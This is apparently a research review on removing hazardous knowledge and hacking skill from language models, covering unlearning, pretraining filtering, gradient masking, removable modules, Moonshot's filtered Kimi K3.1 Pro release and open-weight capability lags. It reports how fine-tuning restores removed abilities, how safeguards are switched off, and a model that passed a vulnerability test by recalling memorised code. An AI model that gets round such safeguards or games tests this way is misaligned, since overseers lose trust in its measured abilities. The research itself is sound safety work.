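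The test cannot prove that information is gone, since a method could hide each fact separately. It also requires independent facts, so it can't measure the removal of a skill such as programming. Barez and colleagues warn that even if removal were complete, a model may rebuild a dangerous ability from harmless knowledge it was allowed to keep. They think unlearning is better suited to deleting particular personal data than to controlling what a model can do. They also warn that removing knowledge may leave a model unable to detect related problems. For example, a model without knowledge of security flaws may fail to detect one in its own code.

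Work published in 2026 has mostly confirmed this picture and begun to explain it. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes an evaluation by Łucki and colleagues in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous abilities of a model treated with RMU. They concluded that unlearning was not meaningfully more robust than training a model to refuse. The survey also covers research suggesting that some methods leave the model in a state where a small change to its weights can undo the unlearning. Researchers have responded by training models to withstand the most damaging small change they can find.

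*Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes incomplete erasure to "spurious suppressors", which block the expression of knowledge without removing it. Its proposed method tries to prevent these from forming and reportedly outperforms earlier methods. Such claims need independent testing. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, a technique built to withstand fine-tuning, and after a thorough search they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model.

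### Suppression during pretraining

If a finished model is hard to change, a developer might do better to suppress hazardous knowledge during training. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined this idea with filtering in *DETER*. Like Rathi and Radford, they used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology.

The researchers started with a large collection of educational web pages. They used a classifier to rank the documents by medical content, discarded the most medical 20% of the text, and pretrained a model on the remaining 80%. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they inserted one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the discarded documents. That step made the model worse at predicting medical text, while the ordinary steps continued to teach it everything else. Gradient ascent often ruins a finished model, but here ordinary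 training may have kept repairing the unintended damage.

Glarou and Jaggi measured tamper resistance by fine-tuning each model on medical papers from PubMed and counting the tokens it needed to predict unseen papers as well as a model pretrained without filtering. At 1.03 billion parameters, the filtered model needed 0.10 million tokens and the suppressed model needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. Applying RMU to the filtered model after pretraining raised the requirement only to 0.15 million. Filtering individual tokens, without suppression, raised it to 0.23 million.

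The advantage over filtering alone was 3-fold for the smallest model, which had 113 million parameters, and rose to 4-fold, 14-fold and 20-fold as the models grew. The researchers used a weaker suppression setting for the largest model, so the last increase did not come from a stronger setting.

Suppression did some damage to the knowledge that Glarou and Jaggi wanted to keep. They measured how much less probable the correct answers to test questions were under each model than under the unfiltered model. In the largest model, this penalty was 4.09 for medicine, 0.59 for biology and 0.16 for other subjects. Filtering alone had already caused 0.44 of the biology penalty, so suppression added only 0.15, much less than it added to the medicine penalty. It also damaged biology less than token filtering or RMU did. In the smallest model, however, it damaged biology slightly more than any of the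 alternatives.

Some versions of the method looked much more effective than they were. Training programs keep a running record of recent adjustments to the model to guide the next one. When ordinary training and suppression shared that record, the finished model seemed far worse at medicine, but nearly all of the extra deficit disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning. Sharing the record also severely reduced the model's knowledge of biology, and keeping separate records avoided most of this damage. A high error at the end of training is therefore weak evidence that knowledge has been removed, whenever the suppression takes place.

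The 20-fold result is encouraging as a comparison between methods, but the barrier is tiny. Two million tokens is about 300 scientific papers, assuming 7,000 tokens each, or 0.010% of the model's pretraining data. Every model reached the unfiltered level on PubMed text during Glarou and Jaggi's attacks. On medical questions, the suppressed model still scored below the filtered one after longer fine-tuning, but by then it had no advantage over the model trained with token filtering. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained only one model of each kind and did not test hazardous subjects. They suggest combining suppression with token filtering, but this remains untested.

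### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

A developer could also let the model learn the hazardous subject, but train it so that the knowledge collects in a part of the model that the developer can later delete. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the general technique. In ordinary training, each text can change every weight, whereas gradient routing lets the developer decide which weights each text can change.

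*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, refined this with selective gradient masking. The method reserves a small share of the parameters in each layer for the unwanted subject. Training on text labelled as belonging to that subject changes only the reserved parameters. For some of the other text, the method switches the reserved parameters off, so that the model learns to work without them. Text without a reliable label trains the whole model as usual. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

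Gradient masking tolerates labelling errors better than filtering does, and such errors are common. Shilov and colleagues note that when the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* was set to catch 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. If a filter misses a document, the model learns from it normally. With gradient masking, the reserved parameters have already specialised in the subject, so they tend to absorb much of what an unlabelled document teaches.

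The researchers measured this by trying to remove Spanish from a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved parameters, the model performed as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. The leakage shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

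In a more realistic experiment, the researchers trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. Restoring that knowledge took 92 million tokens of fine-tuning on biology, compared with 13 million after RMU. Strict filtering, which also discarded medicine, chemistry and environmental science, was just as resistant to fine-tuning, while filtering out only biology raised the requirement to 85 million tokens. The advantage over strict filtering was that the model kept more knowledge of those related subjects, but it needed roughly 5% to 6% more computing power to reach the same general performance. The models were too small for WMDP to give meaningful results, and the researchers expect that someone could still supply the missing information in the prompt.

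The developer can keep a copy of the full model and delete the reserved parameters from another copy to get a reduced one. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues extended this idea to several subjects in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026). Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each restricted subject to a core that is always active. They trained a model of 800 million parameters with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. Each of the four modules can be on or off, so one training run yields 16 possible versions. Training separate filtered models for just five versions would take five times as much computing power.

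GRAM came close to filtering both in what the model kept and in what it lost, and it did better than filtering when the researchers labelled only half of the text. In that test, GRAM scored 0.60 and filtering 0.85, where lower is better. The score is the amount of ordinary training needed to predict text on a removed subject as well as the restricted model does, as a fraction of the training the unrestricted model had. A score of 0.60 does not mean that 60% of the virology remained, because general knowledge of English already helps a model predict a virology paper.

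Roland and colleagues tested models of up to 5 billion parameters and found that removal was more effective in larger models. But their fine-tuning test used only about 0.5 million tokens, and they expect larger amounts to restore some of the knowledge even after filtering. They also acknowledge that it may be impossible to cleanly separate a dangerous ability from a useful one when the two overlap heavily. They don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

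All of this requires planning before pretraining. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes REX, a method for moving hazardous knowledge after pretraining in a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token. REX adds new sub-networks, trains the model to shift the hazardous knowledge into them, and then deletes them. Relocation alone left a good deal of the knowledge in place. The remaining parameters still accounted for 30.5 to 36.6 points on WMDP's biology questions until a separate cleanup step removed the rest, so the result depends partly on how well the cleanup withstands further training.

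### Keeping the knowledge behind a marker

*Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) questions whether developers should remove hazardous knowledge at all, arguing that a model needs to understand hazardous material to tell it apart from harmless material in the same field. The paper's method, Token Inoculation, further trains a finished model on biology papers with a special marker in front of each hazardous sentence. In a second round of training, the model learns to answer a set of hazardous questions when the marker is present and to refuse them when it is absent. The provider then runs the model without the marker, so it refuses hazardous questions by default.

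For Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters, accuracy on WMDP's biology questions fell from 79.2% to 17.9%, which is below the 25% expected from guessing because refusals earn no marks. Average accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell from 79.7% to 74.2%. Ordinary refusal training reduced biology accuracy further, to 1.9%, but it also reduced general-knowledge accuracy to 47.9% because the model refused so many harmless questions. RMU came closer to the first result, with 22.9% on biology and 72.7% on general knowledge.

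Token Inoculation differed more clearly from RMU when the model had to write its own answers. Models treated with RMU hardly ever refused and mostly gave wrong answers, but a wrong answer can still contain useful details. Lee and colleagues used other language models to judge the responses. These judges found potentially usable hazardous detail in 45.0% of the original model's answers, 13.8% after RMU and 6.9% after Token Inoculation. However, the model treated with Token Inoculation refused 30% of ordinary virology questions, which is a considerable drawback for legitimate users.

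In another experiment, the models with more knowledge of the hazardous material also refused more selectively. This fits Rathi and Radford's view that a model trained with token filtering can refuse a whole subject but cannot distinguish between its parts.

Token Inoculation can suit a hosted model because the provider controls whether the marker reaches it. Users who typed the marker into their questions gained nothing, and the model refused slightly more often. The method does not protect released weights, because they contain all the hazardous knowledge, including answers the developer trained the model to give. Theft of a hosted model would defeat it for the same reason. Lee and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who hold the weights.

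### How much retraining each method has withstood

Token counts from different studies are not directly comparable, so comparisons within a study are more reliable than comparisons between rows of the table. Filtering whole documents withstood 0.10 million tokens of fine-tuning in Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, 85 to 92 million in the Wikipedia experiment and up to 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*. Some of this gap exists because the studies defined recovery differently. Glarou and Jaggi's models had to match an unfiltered model that had not trained specifically on PubMed, so a little training on the style of PubMed papers may have helped them catch up. In the Wikipedia experiment, the model to match had already trained on the same kind of articles.

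| Method | When developers apply it | What the model loses | Further training withstood | Largest model tested (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents (*Deep Ignorance*) | Before pretraining | Knowledge in the discarded text; very little general ability | Up to 305 million tokens, which Maiwald and colleagues price at under $100 | 6.9 billion |
| Filtering single tokens | Before pretraining | Medicine and a little biology | 13 times as many tokens as unlearning, according to Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion |
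| Unlearning with RMU | After training | Mostly the ability to express the knowledge | 13 million tokens in the test by Shilov and colleagues; 0.15 million in that by Glarou and Jaggi, on a filtered model | About 47 billion, in the study by Li and colleagues that introduced it; 8 billion in Deeb and Roger's retraining tests |
| Suppression with filtering (DETER) | During pretraining | Medicine, some biology and a little general ability | 2.09 million tokens, 20 times as many as filtering alone | 1.03 billion |
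| Selective gradient masking | During pretraining, with deletion afterwards | Biology; 5% to 6% of training efficiency | 92 million tokens, the same as strict filtering | 254 million |
| Removable modules (GRAM) | During pretraining, with modules switched off afterwards | The chosen subjects; little else | About as resistant as filtering in a test with 0.5 million tokens | 5 billion |
| Token Inoculation | After pretraining | Willingness to answer, and some general accuracy; the knowledge stays | No protection claimed once an attacker has the weights | 14 billion |

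## Removing hacking skill from a model that can program

Most removal experiments have targeted a body of knowledge, usually biology or medicine, and measured how much of it a model could still state or predict. Roland and colleagues gave GRAM a removable cybersecurity module, but they judged it by how well the model predicted text about security. A model might predict that text badly and still be able to break into a computer. To find out whether developers can remove hacking skill, someone has to attempt the removal on a model that programs well and then test that model on hacking tasks.

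### The argument from general ability

Sceptics expect attempts to remove hacking skill, or knowledge of any other subject, to fail because a sufficiently capable model can work out the missing material from related subjects. The developer can prevent this only by removing those subjects too, or by making the model worse at reasoning. On this view, *Deep Ignorance* got good results because its models were small, and the same filter would be much less effective on a model that reasons well.

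General ability can make up for missing material only if that material follows from what remains, and often it doesn't. Even a brilliant chemist needs trial results to know the dose at which a new medicine starts to harm the liver. Reasoning can narrow the range of likely answers, but it can't replace the measurement. Two of the filtering experiments support this. As Maiwald and colleagues' protein models and Rathi and Radford's language models grew, the filtered versions fell further behind the unfiltered ones, although the argument from general ability suggests they should have caught up. However, none of these models was large enough to reason at length, so the trend could still reverse.

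Models can sometimes recover a fact that their training data implies but never states. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a language model on the distances between known cities and one city identified only by a number. The model could then say that the unnamed city was Paris. They found this ability unreliable, especially in smaller models and for more complicated patterns. Still, a filter that removes every document stating a fact may fail if many other documents each contain a hint. The model could infer the city because the distances were enough to identify it, and without them even a much better model could only have guessed.

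Skills are easier to rebuild than facts, especially when the learner can check its own work. A model that has never read about a certain kind of software flaw can write code, run it, read the error message and try again, perhaps hundreds of times in an afternoon. By contrast, a biologist may wait days to learn whether one experiment worked. Developers already train models this way through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a program checks the results, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Practice at fixing difficult bugs therefore makes a model better at hacking too.

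The argument is therefore stronger for hacking than for biology, where more depends on specific findings that a model can't deduce. Even when an attack relies on a fact, such as a published flaw in an old system, anyone can look it up, so removing it from the model achieves little. The argument is just as strong for writing a convincing fraudulent email, which no filter could prevent without also making the model bad at writing ordinary emails.

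Hacking and programming are different skills, though. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, did well on standard benchmarks but performed significantly below the latest frontier models on hacking tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers a possible explanation. If Moonshot trained K3 partly on answers from Anthropic's Claude (known as distillation), those answers would have contained few examples of advanced attacks, because Anthropic blocks such requests. K3 could then have learned to program well without learning to exploit flaws equally well. The test scores can't establish whether Moonshot did this. But if the explanation is right, withholding examples holds back hacking skill, at least for one generation of models.

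### What Moonshot took out

Moonshot tried deliberately withholding examples with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It announced the model on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 5 November. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more post-training. Most of the added training was reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task.

During this work, the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general data used for mid-training, an intermediate stage after pretraining, and to a set of security tasks in the reinforcement learning. By this account, nobody had intended to teach the model to hack, and it gained the ability as a side effect of training on a broad collection of programming data.

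For the open-weight release, Moonshot removed the security-related data from both stages and kept the general programming tasks. Unlike the models in *Deep Ignorance*, K3.1 Pro started from an existing model, K3, so it inherited whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining.

The company measured the effect with its own exploit test, which uses recently disclosed vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on many servers. The model receives the program's source code, a compiled copy and a short hint. It has to make the program run code the model supplies, with the software's usual protections switched on. It passes if any of three attempts succeeds. The hint makes the test easier than finding an unknown flaw, and a real intruder would also have to reach the target and avoid detection. But building a working exploit is one of the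 harder parts of an attack.

A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3 had solved 33.3%. Moonshot has not published the tasks, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison. It still deserves credit for reporting scores with and without the cuts, which OpenAI did not do for the filter it applied to gpt-oss.

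### Where the remaining skill came from

The score rose by 47.7 points from one model to the next with the filter, and would have risen by 57.2 points without it. About five-sixths of the improvement therefore remained even though Moonshot had removed the security data it could identify. This is the best evidence so far for the argument from general ability, because it comes from a large model, uses real exploit tasks and includes a version without the filter.

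Another possible explanation is that the filter missed a good deal of security material, which is hard to separate from ordinary programming. A report of a crash caused by a badly handled input, for instance, also shows how to crash the program. Reinforcement learning may also have made K3.1 Pro better at using what K3 already knew. Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, says Moonshot's team credited the better general quality of its programming data. He concludes that filtering slows gains in hacking ability but doesn't stop them while general programming keeps improving. His explanation fits the scores, but so do the others. Moonshot could test them by training further versions with looser and stricter filters. If stricter filters kept lowering the score, leftover security material would be the likely cause. If the score settled at a high level, the skill would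 have to come from general training or from what K3 already knew.

Moonshot's comparison with other models gives some reason to think that a better filter could do more. The figures below, all percentages, come from the full table of scores, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 reprinted. Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE test programming, and ExploitBench tests exploit building.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | DeepSWE v1.1 | ExploitBench | Moonshot's exploit test |
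|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (as released) | 65.7 | 75.5 | 74.7 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.3 | 77.0 | not given | 85.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 41.8 | 66.9 | 54.4 | 57.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.4 | 74.2 | 91.0 | not given |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.2 | 74.1 | 100 | not given |

Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 are almost level on both programming tests, yet Opus 5.5 is 16 points ahead on ExploitBench. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, two open-weight models from other Chinese developers, are almost level on Terminal-Bench but nearly 29 points apart on Moonshot's exploit test. Such gaps should be rare if hacking ability simply followed from programming ability, so part of the skill seems to come from something more specific, which a developer might be able to withhold. The comparison is rough because Moonshot combined its own runs with scores reported by other companies and public rankings,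 and Maier warns that it doesn't compare like with like. DeepSeek's 10-point lead over GLM on DeepSWE also suggests that general ability explains some of their gap on the exploit test.

Reports give scores with and without the filter only for the exploit test, so it is unclear whether the filter made K3.1 Pro slightly worse at ordinary programming. Any loss was too small to stop the model from improving on K3. Arena, which ranks models by how they perform for real users, placed K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models and thirteenth overall in a ranking of AI agents. IT之家 says the ranking used more than 17,500 sessions of long practical tasks. One of the largest improvements was in running commands reliably. K3.1 Pro was 7.9% better than the average model at this, whereas K3 had been 4.5% worse. Breaking into systems requires this reliability as much as installing software or running tests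 does.

### How much time the filter bought

The loss of 9.5 points can be turned into days by asking how long Moonshot's unfiltered training took to gain that much. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July and K3.1 Pro on 23 October, 99 days later. If the score of the unfiltered version rose in a straight line between those dates, then

time bought = 99 × (90.5 − 81.0) / (90.5 − 33.3) ≈ 16 days

An unfiltered version from about 7 October would have been roughly as good at the exploit test as the model Moonshot released. The filter still had an advantage over stopping early, because Moonshot could keep the last 16 days of progress in everything else. Moonshot also waited 13 days after launching the hosted model to publish its weights, which delayed the open-weight version almost as long as the filter delayed exploit skill, by this estimate.

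A straight line is a poor description of progress near the top of a test. A model that solves 90% of the tasks can't gain another 20 points, and the last tasks are usually the hardest. A common remedy is to measure progress in odds, meaning the number of successes for each failure. K3 had odds of 0.5, the released K3.1 Pro about 4.3 and the unfiltered version about 9.5. Suppose that the odds multiply by the same factor every day, so that their logarithm rises in a straight line. Then

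time bought = 99 × ln(9.5 / 4.3) / ln(9.5 / 0.5) ≈ 27 days

Both estimates assume that the release dates reflect when Moonshot reached each level of ability and that progress was steady between releases. Progress may have been uneven, because the company greatly increased its reinforcement learning during this period. If most of the gain came in the last few weeks, the filter caused a shorter delay than either estimate.

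The test may also be very small. All five reported scores match a whole number of tasks out of 21, with K3 solving 7, GLM-5.3 solving 12, the released K3.1 Pro 17, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 18 and the unfiltered K3.1 Pro 19. A multiple of 21 would fit as well, but if there are only 21 tasks, the filter made a difference of two tasks. The estimates would fall to 8 and 15 days if the released model had solved one more task, and rise to 25 and 37 days if it had solved one fewer. If the filtered and unfiltered models were equally skilled and differed on just two tasks, the unfiltered one would solve both a quarter of the time by chance. The filter probably had some effect, since removing practice in a skill ought to weaken it, but two to four weeks is a rough guess at the delay.

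The filter looks more effective when judged by failures. The unfiltered model failed on 9.5% of the tasks and the released one on 19%, so the filter doubled the failure rate. This matters if an attack involves several steps that all have to work. An attacker might need five exploits in a row, each about as hard as the test tasks. If success on one doesn't affect the others, the unfiltered model would complete the chain 61% of the time and the released model 35% of the time. A failed step may also alert the victim.

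An attacker who can fail without consequence can try again. If a second set of three attempts had the same 81% chance of success as the first, the two sets together would succeed 96% of the time, more often than the unfiltered model does with one set. The true figure would be lower, because a task the model has failed three times is probably one it finds hard. But someone attacking copies of a program on their own computer can keep trying for as long as they have computing time, so the doubled failure rate protects best against attackers who get only one chance.

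None of these figures accounts for retraining. Anyone with the weights can train the model on the security material that Moonshot left out, and nobody has reported how much training would recover the lost points. The model's size makes this expensive for now. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its weights fill about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes compressed. That is too large to run or train on an ordinary home computer, so an attacker would have to rent powerful machines or use a company that hosts the model, and in either case the provider might notice. This obstacle comes from the model's size and would exist without the filter.

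### Behind the frontier, but without a guard

Moonshot justified the release partly by comparing K3.1 Pro with hosted models. It said it aims not to publish weights that extend the "absolute frontier" of hacking ability, as The Indian Express reports, and that K3.1 Pro was still behind proprietary models that had been public for at least three months. ExploitBench supports the claim that K3.1 Pro was behind proprietary models, since both American models in the table score well above it. The gap may be smaller on other tests. Colville mentions an important security benchmark on which Anthropic's Mythos 5 is only three points ahead. Mythos 5 is more recent than the Anthropic model that had been finding vulnerabilities by the thousand.

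Safeguards make the comparison less reassuring, because a model that scores 75% and always helps may be more useful to an attacker than one that scores 91% and usually declines. Someone who asks a hosted Claude model for advanced help with an attack first has to get past Anthropic's classifiers, which block such requests. When the British and American government institutes evaluated K3, they switched off the safeguards on the American models, and The Decoder notes that this revealed abilities almost impossible to reach through the public versions. Artificial Analysis, an independent company that tests AI models, found that K3.1 Pro never refused a question on safety grounds, according to Colville.

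Moonshot's rule also permits the company to publish a more dangerous model whenever hosted models improve, so it would not permanently keep any particular attack out of public models. The rule could still keep defenders who have access to the best hosted models slightly ahead. Moonshot argues that open access helps others as well, such as teams checking old software that rarely gets a security review.

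### When other developers don't remove the skill

In Moonshot's table, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 85.7% of the exploit tasks, more than the released K3.1 Pro. If that version of DeepSeek is freely available, attackers could already download a better model than K3.1 Pro, so Moonshot's filter did not delay their access to capability up to that level. The filter could only have delayed the improvement from 85.7% to 90.5%, which may be a single task, and only until another developer publishes a model that strong.

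Artificial Analysis ranked the two differently on its security benchmarks, where Colville reports that K3.1 Pro scored higher than any other open-weight model. If that ranking is more accurate, the release made more hacking ability freely available than before, despite the filter, and an unfiltered release would have added still more. Moonshot's restraint would then have delayed that further increase for everyone, but by no more than the few weeks already estimated unless other developers showed similar restraint.

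There are signs that Chinese developers might. Z.ai, the developer of GLM, recommended filtering in a September report with the safety organisation Concordia AI. A DeepSeek researcher told a conference in early November that his company was exploring whether to restrict some abilities. Chinese developers also had a legal reason to take an interest, because the government had just proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools.

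Moonshot had removed security data in general, whereas Tencent tried to keep the "defensive" content when it trained Hy4, an open model released on 4 November. It filtered out material on exploit development, reverse engineering and penetration testing, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*. But offensive and defensive knowledge overlap. Penetration testers break into their clients' networks with permission so that the clients can fix the weaknesses, and analysts take malicious software apart by reverse engineering to learn how to stop it. A model that lacks both skills will be less helpful to a hospital's security team. The defensive material also has to explain what makes a program unsafe, and an attacker can start from the same explanation.

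A narrower filter might preserve more of a model's useful skill. Locating a flaw precisely enough to repair it usually takes fewer steps than turning it into a working exploit, which may require combining several weaknesses in the right order. A developer could try to remove only the ability to write exploits, although defenders also use them to prove that a flaw is serious enough to fix first. Moonshot's test measures exploit writing, and most of that ability survived a filter that covered all of security. Tencent might have done better if it applied its filter from the start of pretraining, but judging that would take exploit scores for Hy4 and for an otherwise identical model trained on the full data.

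## How many months until a capability is widely available

Moonshot's filter may have added two to four weeks to a lag that exists even when no developer removes hazardous knowledge. The best open-weight models have trailed the best hosted models for years. Several groups have measured this lag, and most of their estimates fall between three and ten months. That is a wide range for anyone planning defences, and much of it comes from differences in what the groups measured.

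### Timing the gap

The simplest way to measure the lag is to pick a score on a test and count the months between the first hosted model to reach it and the first open-weight model to do so. OpenAI's hosted model o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, set new highs on several tests. The open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 reached some of the same scores on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. An independent analysis in 2026 repeated this measurement for about 110 scores across 17 tests. In that analysis, the current lag was four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers are not supposed to see.

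Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag between that date and the day in question was four months. In October 2025, Epoch AI had used a similar method on data going back to January 2023 and got 3.5 months, which it reported as about three. That estimate was very uncertain, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months, and open-weight models had sometimes caught up completely.

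The four-month estimate depends on what Epoch AI counts as "not significantly better". Epoch resampled the test results many times and recalculated every model's score. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5% of these recalculations, so it could be somewhat worse and still count. When Epoch required a higher score outright, the 2026 lag rose from four months to six. Epoch also found that open-weight models trailed by 8 index points on average and that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, which makes the gap about seven months of progress. Four months is therefore near the low end of what Epoch's data support.

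In July 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking separately in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compared the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with earlier hosted models. AISI gave the models 70 short tasks of varying difficulty and allowed five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best hosted models from February. V4-Pro matched a model released five months before it.

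The Institute also placed the models in simulated company networks, where an attack needs many steps in the right order. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The Institute therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten in its internal tests of models from January to September 2025.

Using 291 tasks and the help of ten security professionals, the AI safety firm Lyptus Research estimated the longest hacking task, measured in a human expert's working time, that a model can complete half the time. Open models were about 5.7 months behind the best hosted models, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Since 2024, the length of task that the best models can handle has also doubled about every 5.7 months, so open models could handle tasks roughly half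 as long as the best hosted models could.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into its own hacking index, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that in October 2026, GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, matched the scores the best hosted models had reached six to seven months earlier. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had earlier used other groups' data to put the general lag at four to eight months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects the organisation's findings, adds a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture. It also estimates that a model that fits on a consumer graphics chip matches the frontier within a year.

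| Who measured it | What they compared | Lag | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General index, January 2023 to October 2025 | About 3 months | October 2025 |
| Epoch AI | General index since January 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule | May 2026 |
| AISI | General ability, from outside data | 4–8 months | December 2025 |
| Independent analysis of 17 tests | Public tests | 4–6 months | 2026 |
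| Independent analysis of 17 tests | Private tests | 8–10 months | 2026 |
| AISI | Hacking, models from most of 2025 | 6–10 months | 2025 |
| AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months | July 2026 |
| Lyptus Research | Hacking, by length of task | 5.7 months | 2026 |
| Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3 on a combined index | 6–7 months | October 2026 |
| Epoch AI | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months | September 2026 |
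| Epoch AI | Models that fit on a consumer graphics chip | A year or less | August 2025 |

### Why the estimates differ

The difference between public and private tests is the largest in the table. Developers can train towards a public test, deliberately or not, and its answers can end up in the training data. Epoch gives this as one reason its general index may understate the lag. The private figure may overstate it. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty setup by the host can lower the scores. Private tests also tend to cover more hosted models than open ones, which makes it more likely that a hosted model will get an early high score by luck.

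Memory can distort hacking tests too. The security company Irregular planted vulnerabilities in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), code remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined. A model that knows the original program can spot what someone has changed, which is much easier than finding an unknown flaw. This makes the test a weaker measure of skill, but it is less clear that it biases the comparison between open-weight and hosted models, because Irregular had seen hosted models do the same.

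Open-weight models also lag less on short tasks than on long ones. AISI found a shorter lag on its 70 separate tasks than in its simulated networks, though it tested fewer networks and treats the network result as weaker evidence. Jack Clark, in *Import AI 465*, connects this with a common view in the industry that open models can look strong on tests but generalise less well. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells hosted models, but a later test by Vals, a separate company that evaluates AI models, shows a similar pattern. In November 2026, Vals had models try to break into two simulated company networks. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that a restricted OpenAI model achieved about 81% of the objectives and an open-weight DeepSeek model 73%. In the harder network, which led on to a second organisation's systems, the OpenAI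 model achieved 27 of the 31 objectives and the DeepSeek model 21.

Whether there is a lag at all can depend on the skill tested. According to developer Z.ai's own figures, reported in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 beat two leading American models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on a test of finding known vulnerabilities. The lag for that skill was therefore zero or less, but GLM-5.3 trailed both models at building exploits.

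The studies also disagree about whether the lag is growing. AISI saw it shrink for hacking between 2025 and mid-2026. In the analysis of 17 tests, the general lag was shortest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. Both could be right, because Chinese developers have recently put more effort into hacking ability. Epoch's increase from three months to four is too small to show whether the lag is growing, given its wide margins and the change in method. Its newer figure also covers only the period to May. By November, the best score on the general index had reached 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), compared with about 159 for the leading model in the May data. If open-weight models' scores have not risen as quickly, the general lag is now longer than four months.

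All these estimates measure gaps that open-weight models have already closed, because nobody can yet know the length of a gap that is still open. But defenders need to know how long today's best hacking model will remain unmatched. AISI warns that its result does not predict how soon open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that two hosted models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

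### The spread of Mythos-level hacking

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reports that Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months. In July, Drew Dennison of the security company Semgrep told SC Media that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at producing working exploits. Semgrep had found that GLM-5.2 was slightly better than Claude models at detecting one common kind of flaw, but Dennison considered detecting flaws easier than producing exploits.

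Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, gave access first to selected security partners only, and then published the weights. At the end of September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, wrote on behalf of Anthropic that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be chance. By this measure, GLM-5.3 trailed Mythos Preview by four to five months, less than the shortest time Anthropic had expected.

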